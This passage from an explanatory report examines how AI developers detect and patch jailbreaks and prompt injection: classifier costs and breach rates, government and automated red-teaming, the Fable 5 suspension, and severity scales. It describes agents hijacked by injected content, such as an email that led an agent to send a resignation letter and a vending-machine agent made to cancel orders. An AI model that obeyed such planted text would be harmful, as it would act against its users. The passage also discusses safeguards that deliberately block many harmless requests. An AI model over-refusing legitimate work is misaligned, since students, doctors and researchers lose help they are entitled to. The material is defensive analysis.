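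|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version is certainly much cheaper, adding about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7 per cent originally. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker, because breaches were so rare. If the first and final versions were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the final one would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

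Anthropic's headline figure is an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 per cent comes from the original publication. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first generation for their comparison, it refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing, but that result depends partly on who the testers were. For the version with two classifiers in sequence, the paid testers also found no universal jailbreak that fully answered all eight questions. Experts outside that programme later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

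The probe is somewhat less convenient than a separate classifier. It uses the main model's activations, so the operator has to refit it whenever the main model changes, even if the attacks have not changed.

### Testing and fixing in weekly rounds

The revised version of Constitutional Classifiers came out about a year after the original. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much faster rounds with two government testing bodies, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

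In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's researchers found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then combined them with text that hijacked the agent. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

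UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, but others concerned how it had assembled the product. In certain configurations, harmful content could enter or leave unchecked. Retraining a classifier cannot fix that, so an operator who finds a missed attack should first check whether the classifier received it.

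By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off many alarms while developing one. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and given them non-public information about the safeguards. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost several accounts, much as in Chen and colleagues' test of stateful detection.

### Automated attackers

Human testers have time to find only a limited number of attacks, so OpenAI has trained language models to attack its own products. Most of this work concerns prompt injection through emails, web pages or files that an AI agent will read.

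OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent:

1. An attacking model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, makes it better at this over time.
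4. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that succeed, and uses them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a letter of resignation when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. After the loop uncovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. The company did not say how long this took or how much less often the attacks now succeed, so the case shows only that the loop can run.

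OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacking model trained against a group of defending models, which learned at the same time to resist it. In scenarios from an earlier contest, GPT-Red broke through GPT-5.1's defences in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. It also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

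OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each of its main models from GPT-5.3 onwards, and GPT-Red itself in training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that the new model had not simply become less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

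GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. This figure is the least informative about other attackers, because the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and was tested against the same attacker in new scenarios. In Li and colleagues' malware experiments, training on simulated attacks protected a detector only against the kind of attack used in training. The figure also doesn't cover users who try to jailbreak the model themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

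Both of OpenAI's loops change the main model, so each round has to wait for a new version. But the model itself learns to ignore hidden instructions, which protects it even when a separate classifier misses them.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case of a repair to a released model began in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way to prompt Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

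On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, judged both versions very strong. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

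The 99 per cent figure covers the specific technique in the report. Peng and colleagues found that a retrained guard let through a much larger share of unseen variants than of familiar attacks. A test on variants would therefore have shown more about what attackers could do next.

The seriousness of the problem remains disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, and that the government considered its source highly credible.

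The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In spam-filter terms, it had chosen a very low decision threshold. A jailbreak that gets an answer to a request inside this margin is a false negative by the classifier's rules, but it does little harm. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a similar dispute from the week of the launch, when a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

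A wide margin can give the operator early warning, since a trick may show up on nearly harmless requests before anybody makes it work on dangerous ones. The margin does less harm to ordinary users if blocked requests go to an older model. In the earlier example of Elkan's rule, the threshold was a 1 per cent chance of an attack. If the older model's answer makes a false alarm a tenth as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent.

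### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

An operator who receives many reports has to decide which to fix first. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
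- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise, for example if no fix will be possible for a long time.

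The capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before that, no other tool could find the flaw, so the jailbreak would have rated serious. Today every scanner detects it, and the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. The Amazon report would presumably rate at or near zero too, if Anthropic's tests of the other models are right. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, which is a good reason for someone else to do the rating.

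Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main reporting channels and has opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. The severity scale helps identify which reported problems cannot wait for the next scheduled release, as an estimate of expected harm does for retraining.

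A version for several companies followed in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Jailbreak Rating Framework of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its four scores, each from 0 to 3, are very similar to those in the earlier version, and it again gives the most weight to capability gain. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. A shared scale would help companies warn one another, since a jailbreak found on one model may work on others.

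### Who found the attacks

Testers found nearly all the attacks in the published cases described here, whereas spam filters mostly learned from spam that people had already received.

| Case | Who found the attack | Time to the fix | Test of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | One business day | None reported |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Roughly weekly rounds | UK AISI attacked each new version |
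| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to January 2026 | Anthropic's own and paid testers | About a year | More than 1,700 hours of new attacks |
| Atlas, December 2025 | OpenAI's attacking model | Not reported | None reported |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-Red and its earlier versions | About four months between models | OpenAI's own tests |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers | About three weeks | Anthropic and CAISI |

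Reaction time starts when an attacker first uses a trick, so a company that fixes a problem before any criminal discovers it has let no attacks through. These loops are proactive to that extent, but they still work reactively, since each starts from an attack that succeeded against a real system or a close copy of it. OpenAI says it can also feed attacks seen in use into the Atlas loop, but its only example came from its own attacking model.

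Finding attacks internally helps only if criminals would have used the same ones. Peng and colleagues make this a condition for rapid response. GPT-Red found many attacks that human testers had missed, but human attackers may also find some that it misses. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. For such attacks, the company has to notice the misuse in its own traffic or hear about it from outside, and the published cases do not measure how long that takes.

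Piet and colleagues' test of monthly retraining is still the strongest evidence from real use, but the attackers in it were not trying to evade the detector.

### Repeated attempts

Independent tests show that safeguards vary greatly between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, describes testing four leading models with the same attacks. The tests found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. An attacker who can choose between models will use the weakest one that is capable enough, so one company's quick repair may only move the attacker to another model.

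Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, it was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. Low rates like these still leave room for a persistent attacker. If a fraction s of attempts succeed and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

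1 − (1 − s)^k

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4 per cent chance of success per attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts. At 5.7 per cent, it would take about 12. Real attempts are not independent, because a good attacker learns from each failure and becomes more likely to succeed, while repeating a hopeless approach doesn't help. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

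The operator can use those failed attempts to detect an attack. Fifty requests for help with chemical weapons from one account are a strong signal even if the classifier blocks 49 of them. If each request has a 1.4 per cent chance of success, closing the account after the fifth would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from about 50 to 7 per cent. This works only if new accounts are hard to get.

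None of these steps is possible once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the separate classifier and keep using the old version after the developer fixes a problem. According to iAfrica, open-weight models were also generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests. Prompt injection succeeded against one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, within 15 attacks 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

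### When one success may be enough

Rapid response is weak against catastrophic misuse. If one answer gives somebody the missing step in making a weapon, the operator cannot undo that by deploying a new classifier the next day. Barth and colleagues' guarantee for reactive defence also excluded catastrophic attacks. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage.

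They reply that many kinds of misuse require more than one answer. Someone planning a complicated attack may need help over weeks, with follow-up questions whenever a step fails. If the operator blocks the jailbreak after three days, the attacker doesn't get most of that help. People may also try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, perhaps to make the model swear, so the operator may discover it before anybody uses it for something worse.

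Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks that split up requests and disguised answers, and Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. An attacker who gets more wrong answers has to ask more questions. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the loss varied a lot between attacks and that new ones may preserve more of the model's ability.

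The disagreement is ultimately about how likely a single successful jailbreak is to lead to disaster. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 100 times a day, and each use has a chance q of enabling a catastrophe. If q is one in 100,000, fixing the jailbreak in one day instead of 19 cuts the risk from about 1.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If q is one in ten, a catastrophe is almost certain within the first day, so the speed of the fix hardly matters. Nobody knows q for a real jailbreak, and it surely differs between fields. It is presumably far lower for a request to find a common software bug than for one about making a pathogen more contagious.

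The reply also depends on attackers needing a long time to replace a jailbreak. The one serious breach of the final Constitutional Classifiers took 30 hours to find. If an attacker spreads that work over four days and the operator fixes each jailbreak in one day, the attacker has a working jailbreak 20 per cent of the time. CNAS reports that in April 2026 UK AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, two months after developing an automated method that needs only the model's responses. At that pace, an attacker facing a one-day fix would have a working jailbreak 80 per cent of the time. Few attackers have UK AISI's skill and access, although automated methods tend to spread.

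Anthropic's handling of biology follows the same reasoning. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to somebody developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then responded to false positives by rewriting the classifier's constitution with expert advice, generating new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still blocked harmful and ambiguous research. This took several weeks and left the main model unchanged. After the update in August 2026, the system passed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a less capable model, mostly because it let through everyday questions about health and education. Professional work in fields such as virology remained blocked.

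The operator still learns from experience in this arrangement, but its early mistakes affect students and doctors whose questions go to a weaker model, rather than the victims of an attack. These interventions can also put users off. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, who said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them.

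Anthropic has continued to narrow what its safeguards block. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Counting blocked requests cannot confirm that, because a classifier that had started to miss attacks would also block fewer requests. The operator has to repeat the earlier attacks and try new ones each time it narrows the blocks.
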